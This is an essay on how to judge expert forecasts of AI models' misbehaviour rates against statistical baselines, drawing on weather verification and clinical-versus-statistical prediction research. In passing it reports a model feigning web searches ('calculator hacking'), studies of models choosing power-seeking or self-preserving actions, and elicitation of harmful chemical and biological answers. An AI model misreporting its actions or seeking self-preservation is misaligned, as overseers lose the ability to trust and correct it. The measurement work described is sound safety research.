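How skilled a forecaster looks depends on the baseline. Suppose her average Brier score is 0.045 on events that happen 5 per cent of the time. Always forecasting 50 per cent would score 0.25, which is far worse, but always forecasting 5 per cent would have an expected score of 0.0475, which is only slightly worse.

In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score can put all uninformed forecasters at the same zero point if it averages a separate loss for each forecast, as the Brier and log scores do. They conclude that skill has no unique benchmark, and suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best of the uninformed strategies. Which strategy is best depends mostly on what past data a team has.

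### From even odds to regression

The weakest baseline gives every yes-or-no question 50 per cent. It needs no data, yet it does better than many confident people and better than guessing a random number between 0 and 1, which gives an average Brier score of 0.33. It is hard to beat when the questions are close to coin tosses, but it has no sensible equivalent for a misbehaviour rate, because nobody expects a grader to flag half of a model's replies.

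A base-rate forecast requires a list of past cases and a rule for which cases belong on it. Williams and colleagues published the rates of nine kinds of disallowed content for four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Over the first two changes of model, the rate rose in eight of 18 cases, so a base-rate forecast for the claim "this rate will rise with GPT-5.4" would have been 44 per cent for each kind of content. Six of the nine rates rose, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent. A correct base rate b cannot score worse than 0.25 in the long run, because its expected score is b(1 − b), but an estimate from 18 cases may be far from the correct rate. The base rate is hardest to beat when the event is rare and the list of past cases is long.

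If experts answer only yes or no, the baseline must also be a yes or a no. Briggs and Ruppert, in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, show that the best naive answer depends on how bad each kind of error is as well as on the base rate, so it isn't always the more common answer. If missing a rise in misbehaviour is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best naive answer is "it will rise" whenever rises happen more than 10 per cent of the time. An expert who warns about every release would then match the baseline.

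The previous-rate baseline predicts that the new model's rate will equal the old model's. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide for weather forecasters, calls this persistence. It needs only one measurement of the old model, taken with the same grader on the same kind of traffic. It is hard to beat because many rates hardly change. In 14 of the 27 changes that Williams and colleagues list for disallowed content, the new rate differed from the old one by less than a factor of 1.5. An expert can clearly beat this baseline only on the rates that change, and she loses to it whenever she predicts a change that doesn't happen.

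A trend line uses several earlier models instead of one. The rate of hateful content per 100,000 replies went from 11.4 with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1 and 17.8 with GPT-5.2. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these rates gives 31 for GPT-5.4. The measured rate was 39.0, so the trend line was much closer than the previous rate of 17.8. Trend lines fitted in the same way to all nine kinds of content were always within a factor of 1.4 of the measured rate, and were closer than the previous rate for six of the nine.

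The trend lines do much worse one release earlier. Fitted to only GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the line for hateful content predicts 127 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, seven times the measured rate. The lines are less accurate than the previous release's rate for seven of the nine kinds of content, and for extremism they are off by a factor of more than forty. Nobody registered these trend lines in advance, so they illustrate the method's risks better than its merits. A trend is a strong baseline when something pushes a rate steadily in one direction over many releases, but one fitted to two or three points may only extrapolate noise.

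Regression brings in information about the new model itself. Williams and colleagues built such a baseline from OpenAI's set of hard test conversations, using the formula

> log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on the test) + β

The forecast for GPT-5.4 in real use came from estimating α and β separately for each kind of content from three earlier models, then inserting GPT-5.4's test result. Such a baseline needs both test scores and deployment rates for past models, which usually only the developer has. It should be hard to beat if failures have the same causes in the test and in real use, and if there are enough past models to estimate how test scores relate to deployment rates.

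Three models are very few for fitting this formula. On requests about violent wrongdoing, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed the test 1.8, 4.1 and 2.1 per cent of the time, while their real rates were 35.2, 19.7 and 24.9 per 100,000. A line fitted to these points on log scales has a slope of about −0.6, so the formula predicts that a model which does worse on the test will do better with users. For extremism, none of the three models failed the test, so the slope can't be estimated from the data. More elaborate baselines need data from more releases, and for a team with only three, the previous model's real rate may be a harder baseline for experts to beat.

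### Extrapolating rare behaviours from a small sample

These baselines are not much use for a failure that testers have never seen. A company may test a model on a thousand requests and then use it to answer millions, so a response that never appeared in testing can appear after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate that risk from the test requests that came closest to failure.

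The method starts from the elicitation probability of a request, which is the chance that the model's response to that request shows the behaviour. A request that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, so a single test would almost certainly record a refusal. Researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many responses to the same request, or they can calculate the probability of one specific harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. The forecast then takes four steps.

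1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test request.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note what share of the test requests scored at least as high, and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of these shares.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in service, such as one request in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

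The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, the relationship in step 3 is very nearly straight far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores are of this type.

An invented example shows what the line implies. Suppose one test request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its size, for a tenfold increase in the number of requests. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same proportion, to 2.67 for one request in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would therefore produce the harmful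 answer about once in 60 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these and checked them against much larger sets of the remaining requests. They also compared the method with a simpler baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are average distances in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

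| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set elicitation probability, from 1,000 test requests | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better on all three, by a huge margin on the second. Its forecasts of the highest probability were too low only 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for the normal distribution, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake here. But its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 per cent of these forecasts came within a factor of ten, so the method seems to work quite well most of the time. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28 per cent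 must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

The line's advantage over the normal distribution also depends on the size of the test. In forecasts of the highest probability among 10,000 requests, the line had an average error of 2.15 and the normal distribution 2.10 when the test had 100 requests. With 1,000 test requests, the errors were 1.29 for the line and 2.03 for the normal distribution. The ten highest scores out of 100 are not very extreme, so a line through them may not match the real tail well.

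In another experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast the share of developers' system prompts that would make a model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 1.05 powers of ten for the line and 4.10 for the normal distribution. But on scores averaged over random sets of ten questions, the two methods forecast the worst prompt about equally well.

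The study compared two statistical methods and included no forecasts by human experts. It also drew the test requests and the "deployment" requests from the same source, and their numbers differed by at most a factor of a thousand. Real users change what they ask, and people trying to break a model adapt to it. The method is still a clearly better baseline for expert predictions of whether a rare failure will appear than assuming that a count of zero will stay at zero.

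### Skill scores and what they can hide

Once the baseline is fixed, a team can express the expert's advantage as a skill score:

> skill = 1 − (expert's average loss / baseline's average loss)

An expert with an average Brier score of 0.18 has a skill of 0.25, or 25 per cent, against a baseline with a score of 0.24. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who matches the baseline has 0. Skill has no lower limit, and EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters, says that if it is negative, one might as well use the standard forecast instead.

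The formula assumes that a perfect forecast has a loss of zero, but the log loss of a predicted rate is above zero even for someone who knows the exact rate, because they cannot tell which replies the grader will flag. For invented tool results, the measured rate was 207 per 100,000, OpenAI's forecast was 198 and the previous rate was 65. Putting the full log losses into the formula gives this almost perfect forecast a skill of only 6 per cent. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines skill more generally, as the share of the possible gain in accuracy that the forecaster achieved. For a rate, this means subtracting the loss of a perfect forecast from both the forecast's loss and the baseline's loss before dividing. The same forecast then has a skill of 99.8 per cent.

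Pooling different kinds of questions can make forecasts appear skilful when they are not. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where forecasters can do no better than state each island's long-run temperature distribution. If statisticians pool the two islands and compare these forecasts with the average climate of both, the forecasts appear skilful, and this apparent skill grows as the difference between the islands increases.

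Different kinds of misbehaviour can have very different base rates. Suppose that one kind occurs in 1 per cent of its test cases and another in 50 per cent, with equal numbers of test cases for each. The pooled base rate is then 25.5 per cent.

| Brier score | 1 per cent behaviour | 50 per cent behaviour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating each behaviour's own base rate | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.130 |
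| Stating the pooled rate for both | 0.070 | 0.310 | 0.190 |

Someone who states only the two base rates has a skill of 1 − 0.130/0.190, or about 32 per cent, against the pooled rate, but has shown only that one behaviour is rare and the other common, which the team already knew. Hamill and Juras found a similar effect in 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States. A standard score for yes-or-no forecasts was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they averaged separate scores for areas with similar rainfall.

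Using a separate baseline for each behaviour brings the skill in the example down to zero, as it should. But the Brier score still gives little credit for foresight about rare events. A forecaster who predicts the 1 per cent behaviour perfectly and only matches the baseline on the 50 per cent behaviour gets a combined skill of 4 per cent, while one who does the reverse gets 96 per cent. Calculating skill for each behaviour and then averaging gives both forecasters 50 per cent, which seems fairer if the behaviours matter equally. However, one unusual result can dominate the average when a behaviour has only a few questions.

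Hamill and Juras also suggest asking about events that are equally common in every group. For example, a safety team could ask whether each rate will exceed the median of its own past values. Finally, they recommend running the baseline itself through the scoring procedure to check that its skill comes out as zero, which takes little effort and catches many errors.

Skill scores can also give forecasters an incentive to misstate their beliefs, even when the underlying score is proper. In 1973, Murphy examined two skill scores based on the Brier score, one calculated separately for each forecast and the other for a whole collection of forecasts. Both are improper, and the first may encourage considerable hedging, which here means stating something other than one's belief.

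For example, suppose the base rate is 10 per cent and each question's score is the expert's loss divided by the baseline's loss. The baseline's loss is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the expert's errors count 81 times as much when it doesn't. An expert who believes the probability is 30 per cent then gets the best expected score by stating about 0.5 per cent. A safety team that scored people this way would reward them for understating the probability of rare dangers.

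Murphy found that the collective version encourages only modest hedging and is almost strictly proper for collections of 100 forecasts or more. Jolliffe and Stephenson trace the remaining problem to a divisor that depends on the outcomes. A common mistake is to take the base rate from the same questions the expert answers. This makes the score improper and gives the baseline an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known beforehand how often the event would happen in that sample. The score remains proper if the base rate, b, comes from earlier data and the divisor is the baseline's long-run expected loss, b(1 − b).

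One can also subtract the expert's loss from the baseline's instead of dividing. This leaves her incentives unchanged, because the baseline's loss on a question does not depend on what she says. Skill is still a convenient summary for a report, but the differences are better for testing.

### A paired test on five questions

An expert may beat a baseline on a handful of questions by luck. To judge whether this happened, a team can score the expert and the baseline on every question and look at the differences in their losses. Here are five invented questions.

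| Claim | Expert | Baseline | Outcome | Expert's Brier score | Baseline's Brier score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery will become more common | 0.80 | 0.50 | Happened | 0.04 | 0.25 | +0.21 |
| Harassment will become more common | 0.30 | 0.40 | Did not happen | 0.09 | 0.16 | +0.07 |
| A new kind of misbehaviour will appear | 0.10 | 0.30 | Did not happen | 0.01 | 0.09 | +0.08 |
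| Unsafe advice on self-harm will become rarer | 0.70 | 0.60 | Did not happen | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Needless refusals will become rarer | 0.90 | 0.60 | Happened | 0.01 | 0.16 | +0.15 |

A positive difference means the expert did better. Pairing matters because some questions are hard for everyone. Both forecasters did badly on the self-harm question, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that shared difficulty. In this small example, the variance of the differences is less than a third of what it would be if the expert and the baseline had answered unrelated questions with the same spread of scores.

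The sign-flip test asks how surprising the expert's lead would be if she had no real advantage.

1. Add up the differences. The total is 0.38.
2. Assume that the expert is no better than the baseline, so that each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign.
3. List every possible combination of signs. Five questions give 2⁵, or 32, combinations.
4. Calculate the total for each combination and count those that reach at least 0.38. There are four: the actual one, the one with all signs positive, and the two in which only the 0.07 or only the 0.08 is negative.
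5. Divide by the number of combinations. The one-sided p-value is 4/32, or 0.125.

An expert with no advantage would therefore do at least this well one time in eight, so her result is weak evidence. If she had won all five questions, only one of the 32 combinations would have reached her total, giving a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03. That is the smallest p-value five questions can produce. A team that wants a one-sided p-value below 0.05 needs at least five questions, and with exactly five, the expert must win every one. Williams and colleagues used this test for their preregistered comparisons. With 20 categories there are just over a million combinations, and a computer can check them all.

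Step 2 relies on an assumption that can fail badly for rare events. Suppose an event has a true probability of 5 per cent, the baseline says 5 per cent, and an overconfident expert says zero. She beats the baseline by 0.0025 each time the event does not happen and loses by 0.0975 each time it does, so on average she is worse than the baseline. But in 77 per cent of sets of five such questions the event never happens, so she wins every time and the test gives a p-value of 1/32 in her favour. For rare behaviours, the test is unreliable until the record includes a fair number of cases in which the behaviour occurred.

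### How many questions a test needs

Even with well-behaved questions, realistic advantages take a long time to show. Suppose that an expert's Brier score is better than the baseline's by 0.02 on average, which would be a skill of 10 per cent against a baseline that scores 0.20. Suppose also that the differences on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.15. A team wants to run a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level and to have an 80 per cent chance, called the power of the test, of detecting the advantage. The usual approximation for the number of independent questions is

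> n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.15 / 0.02]² ≈ 348

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. About 350 questions are necessary because random variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Detecting an advantage of 0.04 would take 87 questions, and detecting one of 0.01 would take about 1,400. With 20 questions, the team could reliably detect only an advantage of 0.083 or more, so it may miss a smaller one that is still useful.

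These figures assume that the questions are independent, but predictions about one model rarely are. Williams and colleagues reported that rates of hateful content, harassment, extremism and sexual content involving minors all rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4. This shared pattern suggests a common cause, such as a general change in how readily the models refused requests. An expert who guessed that cause correctly would have got four questions right from one insight.

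Survey statisticians have a simple formula for this. If each release contributes m questions, and the differences within a release have a correlation of ρ, then the questions are worth only

> number of questions / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 20 questions per release and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, so the 20 count for about three. Reaching the equivalent of 350 would take more than 110 releases. The correlation of 0.3 is invented, and a team would have to estimate its own, but even a value of 0.1 makes 20 questions worth only about seven.

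Results for successive models are also linked, because the measured rate for GPT-5.1 is the outcome in one comparison and the previous-rate baseline in the next. If chance makes that measurement too high, the data will show a rise followed by a fall, neither of which happened. The same staff may also apply the same theory to every release, so their errors repeat. Meteorologists have long had this problem. Hamill and Juras point out that forecasts for neighbouring places have correlated errors, which rules out some standard tests. Briggs and Ruppert developed a test of skill for sequences in which each observation depends on the one before.

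A cruder remedy is to flip signs by release instead of by question, so that all the differences from one release change sign together. This accounts for any links between questions within a release, but not for links between releases. With three releases there are only eight combinations of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, and a team would need five releases to get below 5 per cent. Flipping each category of a single release separately gives a smaller p-value, but it doesn't test whether the expert's advantage would hold for the next model.

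### When there are no comparable past cases

Every baseline except even odds needs past cases that resemble the new one, and some questions may have none. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection to estimates of human extinction from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer who predicts car accidents can use the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by perhaps 20 per cent. For extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They add that there is no established theory to use instead, as there is for asteroid impacts, which can be estimated from physics.

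The argument is strong for extinction, and it would be wrong to answer it by picking one of those comparisons as a baseline. It is much weaker against predictions of misbehaviour rates. A safety team has measurements of earlier models, often only months old, made with the same grader on similar conversations. The team also learns the answer within weeks. Unlike with extinction, a bad choice of past cases can then be corrected, because everyone will see the baseline score badly.

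Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between extinction and ordinary risks "a matter of degree, not kind", because no forecast has a single correct set of comparison cases. They direct their argument at public policy and accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. In a preface to a later repost of the essay, they say that quantifying forecasts is generally good and that their objection is specific to existential risk from AI.

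Some predictions about models are harder to test against a baseline because there is little relevant past data. With GPT-5.1, Williams and colleagues found a behaviour they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Nobody had measured this in earlier models, so the usual baselines had no earlier rate to start from. One could instead estimate how often a new model brings any new kind of misbehaviour, but the study covers only three changes of model in the GPT-5 series and one known case, which is too little data for a useful base rate. Even for familiar behaviours, baselines are less reliable when a model has new tools or was trained very differently, because its predecessors are less like it.

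For questions about new kinds of failure, which have no past cases to count, a team can use even odds as the baseline, but these are easy to beat if most of the proposed failures never happen. Chan suggests a control group of people who know only basic facts about the model, which may be a better comparison because they can make forecasts without a list of past cases. Comparing their forecasts with the experts' can show whether knowing the model well helps, but not whether either group is accurate enough to rely on.

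## Experts against formulas in other fields

Psychologists compared experts with simple formulas long before language models existed. They scored clinicians, admissions staff, loan officers and political analysts, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI safety staff.

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which a formula and a trained person had predicted the same outcomes, such as students' grades. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, by Pollock, quotes Meehl's count of 16 to 20 studies, depending on which ones are considered relevant. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the person. Grove and Meehl later decided that the exception should have counted as a tie, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction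 Procedures* (1996). They add that the clinicians often had information the formula lacked, which should have helped them.

Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the expert was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were nearly equal in the other 64. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent, depending on the analysis. The pattern was the same regardless of the experts' experience. Because there were so many ties, "formulas beat experts" is too strong a summary, although a formula that only matches an expert is usually cheaper.

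If a formula predicts that a patient will recover and the clinician predicts that he won't, somebody has to decide which prediction to act on. The common objection that a clinician can use both methods doesn't remove that choice. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, lists his defence of the question against such objections among his main contributions.

### Why formulas do well

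In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Expert doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival time.

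Regression chooses the weights that best fit past outcomes. Dawes also tried much cruder formulas. An equal-weight formula puts every input on a common scale, gives each a plus sign if it should raise the outcome or a minus sign if it should lower it, and adds them up. The table shows how strongly several kinds of prediction correlated with the outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

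| Outcome | Human judges, on average | Formulas fitted to the judges | Equal weights | Regression, checked on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges in all four rows and beat regression in three. The exception, psychiatric diagnosis, had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per score. The student grades row had 90 students and 10 inputs, or nine students per input. Dawes reports that regression may need 15 to 20 cases per input before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do, because with fewer cases it fits chance patterns in the sample.

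Crude weights work because moderate changes in them hardly alter the result. If two inputs are uncorrelated, a formula that gives the first double weight still has a correlation of 0.80 with one that gives the second double weight. Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each problem, fixing only the signs. On average, these formulas did about as well as the ones fitted to the judges' predictions.

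Only five of the 29 clinicians who diagnosed the psychiatric patients did better than equal weights, and none did better than regression. A university vice-president told Dawes that he had used poor judges. Dawes asks people who put their faith in a better expert why that expert should be different, and notes that they had had 25 years to produce one.

### A formula that copies the expert

The second column of figures in the table comes from a method that psychologists call bootstrapping, in which a regression predicts the expert's judgements instead of the outcomes. The resulting formula then replaces the expert, and it can predict outcomes more accurately than she does even though it was fitted only to her judgements, as an invented example shows. A safety researcher predicts how often each of eight models will flatter users, in cases per 100,000 replies. The two things she knows about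 each model are whether it often fails a flattery test and whether its training used ratings from users.

| Model | Often fails the test | Trained on user ratings | Expert's forecast | Fitted formula | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| B | No | No | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| C | No | Yes | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| D | No | Yes | 20 | 40 | 65 |
| E | Yes | No | 50 | 60 | 70 |
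| F | Yes | No | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| G | Yes | Yes | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| H | Yes | Yes | 60 | 80 | 85 |

A regression on her eight forecasts gives a formula that starts from 20, adds 40 if a model often fails the test and adds 20 if its training used user ratings. Her forecasts miss the measured rates by 17.5 on average, and the formula misses by 12.5. She knew the same things about C and D but gave them very different forecasts, while the formula gives both the same forecast.

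Her weights are also wrong. In these eight cases, the measured rate starts at a base of 30, and each of the two facts raises it by 30. A formula with those weights would miss by 7.5 on average, though this understates its error because the weights come from the same outcomes it is predicting. Half of the possible improvement therefore comes from consistency and half from correct weights.

The copy scores better here because the expert's departures from her usual rule were unrelated to the outcomes. They would help if she had noticed something real about a model that the two facts don't cover. Under squared error, she scores better than her copy if, on average, the outcome differs from the rule in the same direction as her prediction does, and by more than half as much.

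In the studies Dawes collected, experts rarely predicted better than statistical models of their own judgements. The models beat 26 of the 29 clinicians and every one of the Illinois judges who predicted grades. The one published exception he knew of was a study by Libby, who asked 43 loan officers which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly, and their models 72 per cent. Goldberg then reanalysed the data after rescaling some highly skewed financial ratios, and found that 72 per cent of the models beat their officers. Dawes added that the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly.

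### The broken leg

Meehl himself described when an expert should overrule a formula. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema this Friday, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, but anybody can verify it, and it will almost certainly stop him from going.

Broken-leg cases can also arise in predictions about AI models. GPT-5.1, for example, misused its web browser in a behaviour called calculator hacking. If the next model had no browser, the previous-rate baseline would still predict calculator hacking at its old rate, but anyone who knew the browser was missing would correctly predict a rate of zero.

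Experts may see broken legs too often. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and an expert overrules it 25 times. Five of these are real broken legs, where the formula is wrong. In the other 20, the formula is right 16 times. She corrects nine errors and introduces 16, which leaves 73 correct predictions. With the same knowledge, she would have got 82 right if she had overruled the formula only ten times, in the five broken-leg cases and five others, four of which the formula had right.

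Organisations may also give up a good formula because its mistakes are conspicuous. Dawes saw a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stop using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis on the grounds that it made obvious errors, although no clinician had ever beaten it in a study. People remember the case when a hunch was right and the formula was wrong. He proposed that clinicians record their own predictions in advance, so that they could not forget the misses.

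### Forecasts of politics and society

A diagnosis concerns one more case from a large population of similar patients. Forecasts of political and social change resemble predictions about AI models more closely, because there is little history to learn from and conditions change. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study of such forecasts. From the 1980s onwards, 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics gave him tens of thousands of probabilities. Many questions had three possible answers, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same.

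Tetlock compared the experts with a rule that gives all three answers equal chances, with rules that extend base rates or recent trends, and with more elaborate statistical models. The experts did only slightly better than the equal-chances rule and worse than the simple extrapolation rules. The elaborate models did best. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-informed outsiders. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, but they still did not beat the extrapolation rules.

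The psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). The Forecasting Collaborative, which Grossmann founded at the University of Waterloo in 2020, invited teams of researchers to predict 12 series of monthly figures for the United States during the first year of the pandemic. The series covered life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for each of the two main parties, political polarisation, and explicit and implicit bias concerning African Americans, Asian Americans, and gender and careers.

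The teams received 39 months of past data for each series they chose and submitted their forecasts in advance for the 12 months from May 2020. The first tournament drew 359 forecasts from 86 teams. Six months later, a second tournament, in which teams could see the new data and forecast the remaining months, drew 546 forecasts from 120 teams. The organisers also collected forecasts from 802 members of the public.

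The study's three statistical baselines were the historical mean of each series, a straight-line trend, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes of the size seen in the past.

To compare series with different units, the researchers divided each forecast's average error by the average month-to-month change in past data. If life satisfaction usually moved by 0.2 points a month and a team missed by 0.3 points on average, its score was 1.5. A score above 1 is not necessarily poor, because predicting a year ahead is harder than predicting next month. The fairer comparison is with the statistical models' forecasts for the same months.

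On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than the simple models or the combined forecasts of the public. The comparison with the public is somewhat unfair to the social scientists. If the true value is 60 and two people predict 40 and 80, each is wrong by 20 but their average is exactly right. A combined forecast therefore has an advantage over a typical team's forecast, even if the people behind it know less.

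Forecasts were more accurate when the team had published expertise in the subject, came from several disciplines, used simpler models, or based its numbers on past data instead of theory alone. The advantage of subject expertise conflicts with what Tetlock found for political specialists. None of these differences shows that changing a team's members or methods would change its accuracy, because the teams chose both themselves. A careful team might have done well with a different method too.

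The study covers few outcomes. All 359 forecasts in its first tournament concern the same 12 series over the same 12 months, and a single event could move several series at once. The study is therefore strong evidence that these researchers had no general advantage in the first year of the pandemic, but much weaker evidence about calmer years. Theory might have been expected to help most during an upheaval, when past trends become less reliable. *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) reports on four further studies by Grossmann and others in which psychologists again predicted societal change no better than lay people.

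In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A* (2023), Grossmann says that a researcher who can explain a phenomenon may not be able to predict its course. He advises social scientists to consider base rates and to ask whether their laboratory results hold "in the wild". The same question applies to safety researchers who use test results to predict how an AI system will behave in deployment.

### Weighting experts by their record

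Even if the average expert is no better than a formula, some experts may be. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), is meant to identify them and give their judgements more weight. Risk analysts have used it for subjects such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions, where data are scarce.

1. Each expert answers the questions of interest and about ten "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know.
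2. For every quantity, the expert states three values: one that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, one with a 50 per cent chance and one with a 95 per cent chance.
3. The analyst counts how many true answers to the seed questions fall into each of the four resulting intervals. A well-calibrated expert should see about 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent.
4. A statistical test gives the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much. This probability is the calibration score.
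5. An information score rewards narrow ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and falls to zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.
6. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

Small differences on the seed questions can greatly change the experts' weights. Suppose one expert's counts from ten questions are 1, 4, 4 and 1, and another's are 2, 3, 3 and 2. Cooke's test gives them calibration scores of about 0.83 and 0.10. If their ranges are equally informative, a difference of two answers gives the first expert about eight times the weight of the second. Luck alone can produce such a gap, since a perfectly calibrated expert's score can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

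Cooke's weights nearly always beat equal weights on the seed questions used to calculate them. Abigail Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), found that they did so in all but one of 33 studies. The dispute is about whether they also do better on other questions. In 2008 Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest and predicted the missing one. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five.

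Cooke replied that leaving out one question biases the test against his method. Dropping a question that an expert answered badly raises her weight, and the test then uses that same question. Colson and Cooke calculated weights from 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent. The advantage shrank, but the weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. This is fairly good evidence that the weights help on further questions of the same kind, but it cannot show that they help on the questions people want answered, because those answers usually remain unknown.

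A safety team could use unpublished test results for earlier models as seed questions. It would have to assume that someone who predicts those results well will also be good at predicting how a new model behaves with real users.

### What carries over to AI models

Dawes's division of labour seems the most useful idea to borrow. Safety staff know which tests and training changes might matter, and in which direction, so they could choose the inputs and leave the adding to a formula. But they have far fewer past cases than the psychologists had. By Dawes's rule, a regression needs 15 to 20 earlier models for each input, and Williams and colleagues had only three models.

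An equal-weight formula avoids estimating the weights, but its total gives only a ranking, not a rate. Converting that total into a rate such as "198 per 100,000" still requires past deployment data. The older studies have the same limitation because they mostly measured correlation, and a forecaster who always predicts ten times the true rate has a perfect correlation. Dawes defended the measure by arguing that most decisions are comparative, such as which students to admit. His argument applies to choosing between three candidate versions of a model, but not to deciding whether the only candidate is safe enough to release.

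New models may also differ from old ones in ways that new students or patients do not. Next year's applicants will probably resemble this year's, so a formula for predicting grades should keep working. If a developer changes how it trains its models, the old link between test failures and real misbehaviour may disappear, and nothing in the formula's output would reveal this. Broken-leg cases could therefore be more common in this field, and staff who know about the change in training are well placed to spot them. Staff can also run the new model before they make a forecast, which no social scientist could do with the society of 2021. For these reasons, safety staff might do better than the experts in the older studies. But they might also overrule the baseline too often, as clinicians did, and none of these studies can show which effect is larger.

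Fitting a formula to an expert's judgements may suit AI behaviour prediction better than regression on outcomes, because it needs only her judgements. In an afternoon, a team could ask a researcher to forecast misbehaviour rates for 60 invented models with different test results and training histories, and fit a formula to her answers. Testing whether the formula predicts the behaviour of real models better than she does would still require outcomes from real releases.

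## AI experiments whose results were predicted in advance

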